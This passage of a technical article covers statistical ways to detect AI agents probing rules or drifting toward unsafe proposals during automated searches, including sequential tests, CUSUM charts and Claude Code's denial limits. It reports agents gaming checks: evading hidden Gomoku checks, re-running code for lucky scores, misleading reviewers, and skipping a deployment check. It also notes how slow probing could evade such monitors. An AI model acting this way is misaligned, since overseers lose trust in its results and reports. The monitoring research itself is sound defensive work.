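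[*V*(*d* + *ε*) − *V*(*d*)]/*ε* ≤ *λ*\* ≤ [*V*(*d*) − *V*(*d* − *ε*)]/*ε*.

If *V* is smooth at *d*, both sides approach the slope of *V* at *d* as *ε* shrinks, so the multiplier is the marginal gain from loosening the constraint. For example, if *λ*\* = 2, allowing violations in 6% of outputs instead of 5% would raise the best possible reward by about 0.02.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that a suitable *λ*\* exists if at least one policy satisfies the constraint by some margin. A total ban on violations doesn't meet this condition, because the share of violations cannot fall below zero.

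The premium is the average gain from breaking a rule among the proposals a search made, while the multiplier is the gain from slightly loosening a limit when the policy is the best one available. *CLAUSE* (2025) applies the multiplier to an agent that answers questions from a knowledge graph with a limited number of tokens. At the optimum, the token multiplier is the extra accuracy that one more token would bring.

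This gain depends on where the limit is. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers on each of eight simulated control tasks. The gain in reward from loosening the limit varied between tasks and between limits on the same task, so a multiplier measured at one limit may be a poor estimate of the multiplier at another.

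#### How training updates the multiplier

Nobody knows *λ*\* in advance, so training usually estimates it with a simple rule, given here as in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning:

new *λ* = max(0, *λ* + step × (measured cost − limit)).

Suppose the limit is 5% violations, the step is 5 and *λ* starts at 0.

| Update | Measured violations | Calculation | New *λ* |
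|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0 + 5 × (0.08 − 0.05) | 0.15 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.15 + 5 × (0.06 − 0.05) | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0% | 0.20 + 5 × (0 − 0.05) = −0.05 | 0 |

In the second update, violations fell but remained above the limit, so the multiplier still rose. The third update removed the penalty, so violations may return.

#### Reading its movements

A rising multiplier means that the violation rate is above the limit, not that it is increasing. With the settings in the table, a constant violation rate of 6% would raise *λ* by 0.05 at every update. If the limit were zero, *λ* could never fall.

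A multiplier is most useful as an estimate of the marginal gain from loosening the constraint when it stays flat above zero and violations are close to the limit. If the multiplier stays at zero, either the constraint isn't limiting the policy or the measurement is missing violations.

Oscillation often comes from the update rule itself. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that the rule adds up past violations, so the penalty can remain high after violations have fallen and low after they return. They borrowed a remedy from engineering called PID control, which sets the multiplier from three terms:

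*λ* = max(0, *K<sub>P</sub>* × current excess + *K<sub>I</sub>* × accumulated excess + *K<sub>D</sub>* × recent increase in cost).

The excess is the measured cost minus the limit. In simulated robot tasks, the first term damped most of the oscillations, and the last reduced overshooting of the limit. The last term can also raise the penalty while costs are still below the limit, so a monitor should record the three terms separately.

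The step size affects the pattern too. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) warns that a large step can cause excessive oscillation. In one experiment by Stooke and colleagues, a large step removed the oscillations in cost, but the multiplier swung between extremes and the reward fell. A jagged multiplier may therefore reflect the training settings more than any change in the policy's behavior.

The size of *λ*\* also depends on the units used for reward and violations. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes *λ*\* ten times as large. Measuring violations in percentage points instead of fractions divides it by 100. If the runs measure reward on the same scale, an analyst can compare them by converting each multiplier to a common unit, such as the reward gained per extra violation in 100 outputs.

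#### Multipliers in language model training

*Safe RLHF* (2023) used a multiplier to balance two learned scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness. Its update changes the logarithm of *λ*:

ln(new *λ*) = ln *λ* + step × *λ* × (average cost − limit).

This keeps the multiplier *λ* above zero. Between the first and second rounds of training, the researchers raised the step from 0.01 to 0.04 and lowered the limit on average cost from 0 to −3. A model with an average cost of −1 would have lowered *λ* in the first round and raised it in the second, with the same behavior.

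Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The multiplier was only one possible cause, because the researchers also collected new human ratings and added prompts that had led earlier versions to give harmful answers.

Many recent uses of multipliers have nothing to do with harm. *Leash* (2025) and *LACONIC* (2026) use them to control a model's average response length. In *Leash*, the penalty rises when responses are longer than the target and falls when they are shorter. The multiplier may rise there just because longer reasoning earns more reward.

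*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the logged multiplier can differ from the weight that training applies. The method builds on GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and divides their scores by the group's standard deviation. If training combines reward and cost before this division, the one that varies more has more influence than its weight implies. Suppose the logged weights are 0.1 for cost and 0.9 for reward, a ratio of 1 to 9. If costs vary five times as much as rewards within the group, the effective ratio is 1 to 1.8. Girgis and colleagues fix this by standardizing reward and cost separately before combining them.

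They tested both versions on a driving model with a target of 99% compliance for each constraint. In the uncorrected version, the drivable-area multiplier came close to its maximum, but compliance reached only 88.7% in tests on real scenes. The corrected version reached 92.8%. After about 2,500 training steps, its collision-avoidance multiplier rose sharply because collision compliance had worsened while drivable-area compliance had improved. This matters for monitoring because a policy can improve on one constraint while getting worse on another.

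The same method can keep other training goals from reducing accuracy. Girgis and colleagues trained models on school mathematics problems, rewarding short answers and treating correctness as a constraint. Their largest model solved 88.7% of the problems, compared with 76.8% for a method without explicit constraints, but it used about twice as many tokens.

Some methods have no multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost of a batch exceeds the limit, so a monitor has to track the costs instead.

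### Constraints that the search must discover

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next one. It often faces constraints that nobody can write down in advance, such as which recipes will produce a stable material. *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2014) ranks candidates by

expected improvement × probability of satisfying the constraints.

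A candidate with an expected improvement of 0.05 and a 20% chance of being feasible scores 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.010. One with an expected improvement of 0.02 and a 90% chance scores 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, so the search tries it first. Until the search finds a region likely to be feasible, it picks the candidate most likely to satisfy the constraints, regardless of expected improvement.

Each infeasible trial lowers the estimated probability that similar candidates are feasible, and each feasible trial raises it. Together, the trials map the boundary between feasible and infeasible candidates. This fits the definition of constraint probing, but the method is also designed to work this way.

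In some applications, the premium cannot be measured even in isolation. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* (2024) deals with designs that produce no score when they are infeasible. The search's predictions can still show how attractive a risky trial appeared beforehand. If the search chose a candidate with a 20% chance of feasibility over one with a 90% chance, its predicted improvement for the risky one must have been at least 4.5 times as large. Storing both predictions with each trial would also let an auditor separate predicted failures from unpredicted ones.

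### EvoUndo and the cost of reversible edits

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain et al., 2026) measured how often a constraint blocks useful changes when agents edit their own software. The constraint was that the system must be able to undo every edit. For example, if an edit changes a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds, the system must first save the old value and be able to restore it correctly.

The researchers gave a language model 600 tasks and one attempt at each. It produced 478 edits that improved the agent's capability on the task, but 197 of them (41%) failed the recovery check, which applied each edit and its undo instructions in different starting conditions and compared the result with the original state.

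The failure rate depended heavily on what the edit changed:

| What the edit changed | Successful edits | Failed the recovery check |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 96 | 0 (0%) |
| Event listeners | 100 | 9 (9%) |
| Several parts at once | 60 | 31 (52%) |
| Tools | 85 | 47 (55%) |
| Files and other resources | 61 | 35 (57%) |
| Middleware | 76 | 75 (99%) |

Middleware here means components that process requests in a fixed order. Only one successful middleware edit passed the check and no configuration edit failed it, so comparing the scores of passing and failing edits would partly reflect what the edits changed. Sah and colleagues counted blocked edits but did not estimate a premium.

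Much of the loss came from the limited set of commands for undoing edits, which could restore settings and tools but not the order of middleware. When the researchers added commands for middleware, listeners, files and network connections, the model wrote working undo instructions for 180 of the 197 failed edits in at most four attempts. This raised the number of edits that were both useful and reversible from 281 to 461, with no change to the edits.

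The command restrictions also caused some rejections. In one experiment with the original commands, 290 of 691 responses used a forbidden command. The rate was 15% on tasks where a separate program had found a solution with the permitted commands, but 48% on tasks where it had found one only with the larger set. A monitor that counted forbidden commands might flag the model for testing the restrictions, even though many of those responses were to tasks with no known permitted solution.

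A simpler safeguard hindered the search even less. On 300 other tasks, saving a copy of only the affected settings let the system undo all 300 edits after a later change elsewhere, while instructions written by the model let it undo 243. When the later change affected the same part of the system, it could undo 159 edits with the saved copies and 131 with the instructions.

The study shows that a constraint with a sound purpose can still block many useful changes because of how engineers implement it. Since the tasks were separate, the study does not show whether a long search would drift toward irreversible edits.

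A high premium isn't good evidence that a rule is right, either. A ban on editing evaluation code could have a high premium because it stops agents from faking their results, or because it blocks repairs like the patch in AIDE². Deciding whether the rule is worth keeping requires an estimate of the harm it prevents, which the premium doesn't include.

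## Testing for repeated attempts on the same constraint

A high constraint premium means that a search could gain by breaking a rule, but not that it keeps trying to. The order of the proposals is better evidence of repeated attempts. In the invented log, 18 of the 200 proposals were rejected for breaking a rule. Of the 18 proposals that came right after one of these, seven (39%) also broke a rule, compared with 11 (6%) of the other 182.

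### Five patterns and their innocent explanations

Constraint probing can leave several patterns in a log, but ordinary searches can produce all of them too.

| Pattern | Measure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Violations cluster after refusals | Violation rate right after a refusal, compared with the rate elsewhere | The search is working on code where the rule often applies |
| Small variations on a refused proposal | How much of the forbidden part returns in later proposals | The proposer is repairing a useful idea |
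| Shrinking distance to the boundary | Distance from the limit in successive proposals | The best permitted solution lies at the limit |
| Unchanged resubmission | Identical fingerprints of the proposed code | The proposer is measuring noise, or has lost its history |
| New description of the same change | Same code or behavior, different stated purpose | A reviewer asked for a clearer description |

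#### Clusters

If the 18 violations fell at random in the log, an average of about 1.5 (18 × 17/200) would directly follow another violation. Seven or more would do so in only about one in 6,000 random orderings, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

But this calculation assumes that every proposal was equally likely to break a rule. Suppose all 18 violations happened while the agent spent 50 proposals working on the test suite. The expected number within that stretch is 18 × 17/50, or about 6.1, so seven would be unremarkable. An analyst can allow for this by shuffling proposals only within stretches of similar work.

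A mistake that the proposer keeps making can also produce a cluster. The developer suzuke had a coding agent write a program to play the board game Gomoku. In about half of its rewrites of one search method, the agent reversed a sign, which made the program prefer losing moves. The error broke no rule and brought no benefit, yet it occurred at a higher rate than violations do after refusals in the invented log.

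#### Variations

In the Gomoku experiment, the agent also returned to a blocked approach in another form. It was supposed to train a neural network and use it to choose moves. Instead, it wrote a conventional search engine that ignored the network, and scored 99.3%. The developer then added hidden checks that required at least 30 seconds of training and some use of the network. In a later run, the agent proposed a pure search engine again, and the checks rejected it. Another version called the network, discarded its output and let the search engine choose the move. This passed the check until the developer made it stricter.

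suzuke saw no intent behind this and thought the agent had simply found the shortest route to a high score. It is one informal account of one task, but it suggests what to measure. The agent changed the code around the forbidden part, a search engine that chose moves without the network, and kept the part itself. An honest repair does the opposite, as when an agent in the Parameter Golf contest trimmed an oversized file and kept the rest of the idea.

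Overall similarity to a refused proposal is a weaker sign of a repeated attempt. Most searches make small changes to an incumbent, so their proposals tend to resemble each other. In EvoTrace, deleted code returned in nearly every run. Log labels may not help either. The Gomoku log, for example, listed the rejected search engine as a crash.

#### Distance to the limit

When a rule has a numerical limit, such as a maximum file size, the log can show how far each proposal was from the limit. If four refused proposals in a row get steadily closer to it, the chance of that sequence would be 1 in 24 if the order were random, because four different distances can occur in 24 orders. For five proposals, it would be 1 in 120.

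A low probability is evidence against random ordering, but few searches propose changes in random order. If larger files score better, a search will end up near the size limit without testing how the gate enforces it. Distance from the limit also isn't a useful measure for many rules, such as a ban on deleting tests, which a proposal either breaks or doesn't.

#### Resubmissions and new descriptions

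A fingerprint of the code is enough to find unchanged resubmissions. These resubmissions matter most when the checker is inconsistent, as a language model reviewer can be. If a forbidden proposal has a 10% chance of passing each independent review, submitting it unchanged ten times gives it about a 65% chance of passing at least once, even if the proposer doesn't understand the rule.

To find a change resubmitted under a new description, an analyst can compare the code of the two versions with comments and formatting removed, or compare what they do when run. The analyst also needs to know why the original was refused, because a new description can be a good response to a refusal. If a reviewer refused a proposal because its explanation left out an important step, the proposer should submit the same code with a better explanation.

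### A sequential test

After a search ends, a monitor can compare violation rates over the whole log. To raise an alarm during the search, it can use a *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test updates the evidence for one violation rate over another after each proposal and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

Suppose an ordinary proposer breaks a given rule 6% of the time and a probing one 40% of the time. A violation is then 0.40/0.06, or about 6.7, times as likely from a probing proposer. A compliant proposal is 0.60/0.94, or about 0.64, times as likely. The test starts at 1 and multiplies by the matching number after each proposal:

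| Proposal | Result | Multiply by | Running ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breaks the rule | 6.67 | 6.7 |
| 2 | Complies | 0.64 | 4.3 |
| 3 | Breaks the rule | 6.67 | 28 |
| 4 | Breaks the rule | 6.67 | 189 |

The thresholds depend on the error rates the designers will accept. For a 90% chance of detecting probing and a 1% chance of a false alarm, the upper threshold is 0.90/0.01 = 90 and the lower one is 0.10/0.99, or about 0.10. The sequence in the table raises an alarm at the fourth proposal. Three violations in a row would raise one at the third proposal, when the ratio reaches 296; after two violations it is only 44. Six compliant proposals in a row take the ratio below 0.10, and the test classifies the proposer as ordinary.

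The upper threshold of 90 limits false alarms because a probing proposer is at least 90 times as likely as an ordinary one to produce any given sequence that reaches it. An ordinary proposer's total chance of triggering an alarm is therefore at most 1/90 of a probing proposer's. Since the probing proposer's chance cannot exceed 1, the false alarm rate is at most 1/90, or about 1.1%. By Wald's approximation, the test needs an average of about eight proposals to reach a decision if the proposer is probing and about seven if it is ordinary.

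The 1.1% applies to one test. A proposer can start probing at any time, so a monitor would normally start a new test after each "ordinary" verdict. In a log of 200 ordinary proposals, that means about 28 tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 27%. Running a separate test for every rule raises that chance further. Pooling all the rules in one test avoids this increase, but then violations of unrelated rules could add up to an alarm.

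The odds that the proposer is probing equal the running ratio multiplied by the prior odds. If one stretch of proposals in 100 involves probing, a ratio of 90 raises the probability from 1% to about 48%, and a ratio of 296 raises it to about 75%.

The two rates need to come from earlier searches. Here they come from the invented log, so using them to test the same log would be partly circular. The higher rate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 61%, because it is based on only seven violations in 18 proposals.

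Even with accurate rates, an alarm shows only that violations are more frequent than expected from an ordinary proposer. A model that has misread a rule would trigger the alarm just as quickly, so someone still has to read the proposals.

### Precedents in computer security

#### Port scans

Attackers often look for vulnerable computers by port scanning, which means trying to connect to many addresses on a network. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) uses Wald's test to detect this. Scanners don't know which addresses are active, so most of their attempts fail, while ordinary visitors usually connect to a computer that exists.

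The researchers assumed failure rates of 20% for ordinary visitors and 80% for scanners. Each failure therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by four. They set the threshold at 99, so four failures in a row are enough to exceed it.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on a day of traffic at each of two research laboratories. It detected all 129 scanners that the laboratories' existing system had flagged, after they had tried just over four addresses on average, whereas the existing system waited for 20. At one site, the new method also detected 96% of a larger group, compared with 15% for the existing system. That comparison is less convincing because the researchers had labelled most of the group as suspected scanners based on how often their connections failed, and the method relies on the same evidence. They acknowledge that this reasoning is nearly circular.

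The test's false alarms suggest how it could misjudge rejected proposals. At the larger site, it wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 apparently harmless machines. Of these, 29 were web crawlers, which visit many addresses to index them, or proxies, which pass on traffic from many users. A search that explores widely could look suspicious for the same reason as a crawler. Another three were only responding to connections that computers inside the network had started. The equivalent in a search would be a proposal that broke a rule because its instructions included the forbidden change, which the stored prompt would show.

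Conditions can also change during the test. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) returned to scan detection in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* because computers and services on many networks come and go, so a connection can fail even when the visitor had good reason to expect it to work. Similarly, if a rule changes in the middle of a search, a proposal can be rejected even though it would have passed under the earlier rule. The stored checker version would reveal the change.

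The test also assumes each result is independent of the others. Jung and colleagues point out that a scanner could avoid detection by mixing failed connections with successful ones. In the test for proposals, about four compliant proposals cancel one violation, so slow probing spread among many compliant proposals could go undetected. A count of violations over the whole search may still reveal the probing.

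#### Queries near a classifier's boundary

Some attacks on image classifiers are a closer equivalent of constraint probing. To find a small change that makes the classifier mislabel a picture, an attacker can submit many slightly different versions and use the outputs to locate the boundary between two labels. Each picture may look harmless, so a defence that examines them one at a time can miss the attack.

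Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, instead compared each new query with the same user's earlier ones. Their detector works as follows:

1. A neural network converts each picture into a short list of numbers, so that a rotated or shifted copy gets nearly the same numbers as the original.
2. The detector finds the new picture's nearest neighbours among the user's saved queries and averages the distances to them.
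3. If the average falls below a threshold, it flags the query.

The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary training pictures sent in random order. The same approach could detect small variations on rejected proposals, but the threshold would have to come from real searches. Randomly ordered training pictures are mostly unrelated, whereas most proposals in a search are deliberate variations on an earlier one.

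Similarity also causes false alarms with pictures. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, give the example of a surveillance camera, which sends many almost identical frames. They therefore added a second step, which checks whether the classifier's confidence scores are related over time. An attacker's scores follow a pattern because the attacker uses earlier answers to choose each query, whereas a camera's frames don't depend on the answers. In their experiments, the two-step method caught all the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless sequences, compared with 42% for an earlier detector.

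The second step would be less useful for a search that learns. Ordinary proposers also use earlier results to choose what to try next, so adaptation alone doesn't distinguish probing from normal work. A monitor would have to find out which result the proposer was adapting to. Later proposals that change only the part that triggered a refusal and leave the forbidden effect in place are stronger evidence of probing than a general tendency to follow the score.

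Lee and colleagues also describe a detector that flags accounts that send many pictures for which the classifier's two most likely labels are almost tied. This detector doesn't use similarity. In a search, the equivalent is counting proposals close to a limit. This has the same weakness as the distance measure, because good solutions may also be close to the limit.

### Denial limits in Claude Code

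Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a simpler rule for repeated refusals. In its auto mode, a language model reviews potentially risky actions, such as shell commands, before they run. When the reviewer denies an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent stops after three denials in a row or 20 in one session, and the system asks a person what to do. If it has no interface for asking anyone, the process ends. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the same limits.

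In one incident at Anthropic, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. These were individual actions instead of complete proposals, but the problem is similar. Anthropic lists the incident with other cases in which an overeager agent was trying to finish the user's task, so repeated attempts don't have to come from a hostile goal.

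Allowing some denials before stopping keeps a single mistake by the reviewer from ending the run. In a test on 10,000 real actions, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions on average to collect 20 false denials. The chance of three false denials in a row is harder to estimate, because when an agent retries a harmless action, the reviewer may block it for the same reason each time.

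According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, Claude Code denies an action if the reviewing server returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out. A faulty connection could therefore produce a run of denials unrelated to the actions themselves, so a monitor should exclude denials without a verdict before looking for probing.

The reviewer also misses violations. It allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. If the misses are independent, it would deny three such actions in a row only about 57% of the time, and a miss would interrupt the streak the rest of the time.

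A sequential test handles interruptions better. With the rates used earlier, two denials, one allowed action and another denial give a ratio of 189, which is enough to raise an alarm even without three denials in a row. The test also accounts for how much the agent did, whereas the limit of 20 is the same for a session with 100 actions and one with 10,000. But the fixed limits are easier to explain to users and don't require an estimate of the ordinary violation rate.

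A single denial would be a poor alarm. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one.

Auto mode also has some protection against new descriptions of the same change. Its reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. The reviewer became worse at catching overeager actions when Anthropic also showed it the agent's messages and tool outputs.

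### Re-runs by automated alignment researchers

The fullest count of repeated attempts comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In that study, agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that make small language models less prone to problems such as deception and flattery. Five agents usually worked on each problem in parallel. They proposed methods, trained models, saw the scores and tried again for up to 48 hours.

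Every method had to pass a review before it ran. The agent first wrote a short paper that described the method without any results. One reviewer, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code to check that it used no test data and no training data from the agent itself or a larger model. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out an important detail. Approval applied only to the exact code reviewed, so any edit required a new review.

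After each run, a separate monitor read the full record of the agent's work, including its written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 checked each suspicious case. Of 1,601 methods, the researchers counted 39 (2.4%) as involving cheating attempts:

| Kind of attempt | Methods | Share of the 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the same model in the hope of a lucky score | 26 | 67% |
| Making training data that copied a benchmark's format | 10 | 26% |
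| Misleading the reviewer about a banned step | 8 | 21% |

The numbers add up to more than 39 because some methods fell into more than one category. None of the 39 became the final method for any problem, and only one, a lucky re-run, reached the top three in its ranking.

The most common kind of attempt was re-running code that had already passed review. The review before each run examined the code, so it was poorly suited to stopping these attempts. A re-run can be identified only from the sequence of submissions.

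#### Lucky re-runs and honest ones

In a log, these 26 re-runs would look the same as the three that Gallego's agent made to measure noise, but their purpose was different. One of the agents studied by Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and decided to try again.

A monitor won't always have access to such reasoning, and an agent could leave its purpose out of it. How the agent uses the scores is a more dependable guide. An agent measuring noise needs all the results, including the low ones, and will usually average them, while an agent that wants a lucky score needs only the highest. An agent that states the number of re-runs in advance and reports every result has little to gain from luck, whatever its purpose.

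#### Missing counts of refusals

The 2.4% includes only detected attempts, so the true rate could be higher. The researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. They don't report how many methods the reviewers refused, or how many of those the agents changed and resubmitted, so we can't tell from the study how often a refusal leads to another attempt on the same rule.

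Two other experiments in the study come close to testing for repeated attempts. In the first, the agent could train with a proposal only after a language model rated it sufficiently surprising. Each refusal used up one iteration, and the agent could resubmit any number of times. The winning methods became more novel, as judged by a larger panel of models, but the researchers don't report how many times the agent resubmitted. In the second, three teams proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453. The researchers don't explain why the other 735 went no further, so these were not necessarily refusals.

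#### When ordinary search keeps breaking a rule

The study counts violations of one constraint in its two largest open-model experiments. Twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to behave more safely in simulated conversations, and another 12 did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. A gate rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model. In the smaller model's run, 69 of 340 scored versions (20%) broke this rule, compared with 84 of 227 (37%) in the larger model's run.

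In both runs, every version that scored higher than the eventual winner broke the rule limiting refusals, and the two winners only just passed. This apparent persistent pressure on the boundary could arise even if no agent is trying to find out how the gate works. A model that refuses more requests has fewer chances to say something harmful, so any search for a better safety score will tend to run into this rule.

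With an ordinary rate of 6%, the sequential test would probably have raised alarms throughout the larger model's run. Using that run's own rate of 37% would prevent most of these alarms, but each violation would then multiply the likelihood ratio by only 0.40/0.37, or about 1.08. Three violations in a row would raise it to about 1.3, which is very weak evidence. For a constraint like this one, a monitor would learn more from what the rejected versions changed than from how often they failed.

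## Detecting drift toward unsafe proposals

A burst of violations may end as soon as the search moves on to other work. Drift lasts longer, so detecting it requires comparing long stretches of the log. In the invented log, the first four blocks of 50 proposals contain two, three, five and eight violations. These counts are small, and several ordinary changes in a search could cause the increase.

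### Choosing what to measure

| Feature | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations | Share of proposals that break each rule | Some kinds of work involve the rule more often |
| Distance to the boundary | Median distance from a numerical limit | The best permitted solution may be at the limit |
| Permissions requested | Share of proposals that ask for network access, passwords or more files | A new task may need them |
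| Files touched | Share of edits to tests, scoring code or protected areas | The search may have finished with the other files |
| Distance from early proposals | Average distance in an embedding space | Any productive search moves away from its starting point |

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. An analyst can average the embeddings of the early proposals and measure how far each later one is from that average. This distance shows that proposals have changed, but not whether they have become less safe. Embedding the edit is better than embedding the whole program, because the incumbent also changes during the search. In the EvoTrace runs on mathematics, Pelleriti and colleagues found that the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants.

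One way to detect drift is to check where each proposal edits the code. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes searches for programs that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in memory. Markers in the code showed which region the search could edit, but the software that applied the edits did not enforce them. In one run of 1,500 iterations, edits escaped the region and the search drifted away from a promising family of programs. Counting the edits outside the markers would have been a simple way to notice this.

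Counting different kinds of violation separately also helps. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on programming problems with a flawed test. In one setup, some programs passed only the example tests shown in the prompt. Most of these were simply incorrect, and few contained hard-coded answers, but the hard-coded answers eventually dominated training. A combined count could have hidden their early growth.

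### Comparing later proposals with a baseline

The comparison has four steps:

1. Fix a baseline period before looking at the results. The first 50 proposals are a natural choice, but two violations in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Earlier runs with the same proposer and similar tasks give a more precise baseline.
2. Divide the later proposals into windows of equal size and calculate every feature for each window.
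3. Correct for the number of features, since every extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. For five features and an overall error rate of 5%, Holm's method ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large.
4. Read a random sample of proposals from the baseline and from the latest window, preferably without knowing which is which.

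The last step matters because a statistical test can find a lasting change that is harmless, such as the rise in restored lines during nearly every EvoTrace run.

### A trend test on the invented log

The *Cochran–Armitage test* checks whether a proportion rises or falls steadily across ordered groups. It gives the four blocks evenly spaced scores, here −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and multiplies each score by the number of violations in its block:

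*T* = (−1.5 × 2) + (−0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 5) + (1.5 × 8) = 10.

If the violation rate never changed, *T* would average zero. The overall rate is 18/200 = 0.09, so the variance of *T* would be

0.09 × 0.91 × 50 × (1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 20.5.

Dividing *T* by its standard deviation gives *z* = 10/√20.5 ≈ 2.2, and the two-sided *p*-value is about 0.03.

This is weak evidence of drift. If two of the eight violations in the last block had been compliant, *z* would be 1.6 and *p* would be 0.10. The result also fails Holm's correction, which requires *p* below 0.01 for the strongest of five features.

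A more serious problem is that the test assumes independent proposals, but violations in the invented log cluster after refusals. If the effect of a refusal lasts for only one proposal, it roughly doubles the variance of *T*, which lowers *z* to about 1.6 and raises *p* to about 0.12. The rising rate can't explain the clustering, because it would raise the expected number of back-to-back violations only from 1.5 to 1.7.

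### Monitoring with a CUSUM chart

A trend test is designed for a fixed set of results, and repeating it after every proposal would produce many false alarms. A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control, is designed for continuous monitoring. It adds up the excess over a reference rate and never falls below zero:

new *S* = max(0, *S* + *v* − *k*).

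Here *v* is 1 if the proposal breaks a rule and 0 if it complies. The allowance *k* lies between the ordinary rate *p*<sub>0</sub> and the higher rate *p*<sub>1</sub> that the monitor should detect:

*k* = ln[(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)] / ln[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))].

With this value, the chart adds up the same evidence as Wald's sequential test, but long periods of good behavior don't offset later evidence of a change.

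The first 100 proposals in the invented log contain five violations, so the baseline violation rate *p*<sub>0</sub> is 5%. *k* should be about 0.072 to detect a doubling to 10%. Each violation then raises *S* by 0.928, and each compliant proposal lowers it by 0.072. *S* starts at zero after the baseline and is at least 1.4 after the third block and at least 5.8 after the fourth.

A threshold of 5 would raise an alarm by the end of the log. By Wald's approximation, an ordinary proposer would cause a false alarm about once in 2,200 proposals, and the chart would take about 130 proposals to detect a doubling of the violation rate. These figures assume that violations are independent, so clustered violations would make false alarms more frequent. They also depend on the baseline. If the true ordinary rate were 9%, which is plausible after five violations in 100, the chart would tend to climb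 even if nothing had changed.

### Finding the cause of a change

Suppose the rise in the invented log is real. It could still have several causes:

| Cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The proposer learned to break the rule | It breaks the rule more often than the original proposer in the same old contexts |
| The incumbent changed | The original proposer also breaks the rule more often when it starts from the new incumbent |
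| Someone changed the model or prompt | The rate jumps at the time of the change |
| The checker became stricter | Old proposals fail more often under the new checks |
| Easy gains ran out | Compliant proposals improve the score less often, and the search moves to other kinds of change |

The searches for memory programs show how large an effect a stricter checker can have. Each program was supposed to keep only 12% of the text. In two of the four later runs, the language model dropped a few characters from the code, which made the program keep all of the text. The evaluator didn't check output length, so it ranked these programs best, with scores of 95.6, compared with 95.7 for no compression. After the researchers restored the missing code, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The researchers also added a length check that labels such programs invalid. In a log that spans this change, violations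 would seem to begin when the check was added, although the proposer had been producing them earlier. Running the new check on every stored proposal would correct the log.

Easy gains can run out well before a search ends. In the EvoTrace runs on competitive programming, the typical search found its best program about halfway through. A proposer that can no longer improve the main code might start editing the test suite. Suppose that in the invented log, five of the first 50 proposals and 20 of the last 50 edited the tests, and that these edits caused all the violations in those blocks. Two of the five early edits and eight of the 20 later ones would then break the rule, which is 40% both times. The proposer would be editing the tests more often but would be no more likely to break the rule when it did.

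#### Replaying old contexts

The most direct way to test whether the proposer itself has changed is to give the current version the contexts from early in the search:

1. Take the saved contexts of the first 50 proposals, including the old incumbent and instructions.
2. Generate ten new proposals from each context with the original proposer and ten with the current one.
3. Run the same version of the rule checks on all of them, without letting any proposal enter the search.
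4. Calculate a violation rate for each context and compare the two proposers across the 50 contexts. Ten proposals from one context are not ten independent cases.

The incumbent, instructions and checker are then the same for both proposers, so a clear difference must come from the proposer. Repeating the procedure with the last 50 contexts shows how much the circumstances matter. An invented result might look like this:

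| Proposer | Violations in early contexts | Violations in late contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 15% |
| Current | 5% | 16% |

Here the circumstances explain nearly all of the rise. If the current proposer had broken rules in 16% of its proposals in the early contexts, learning would be the likely explanation. If someone replaced the model during the search, a third set of replays, using the new model before any learning, can separate the effect of the replacement from the effect of learning.

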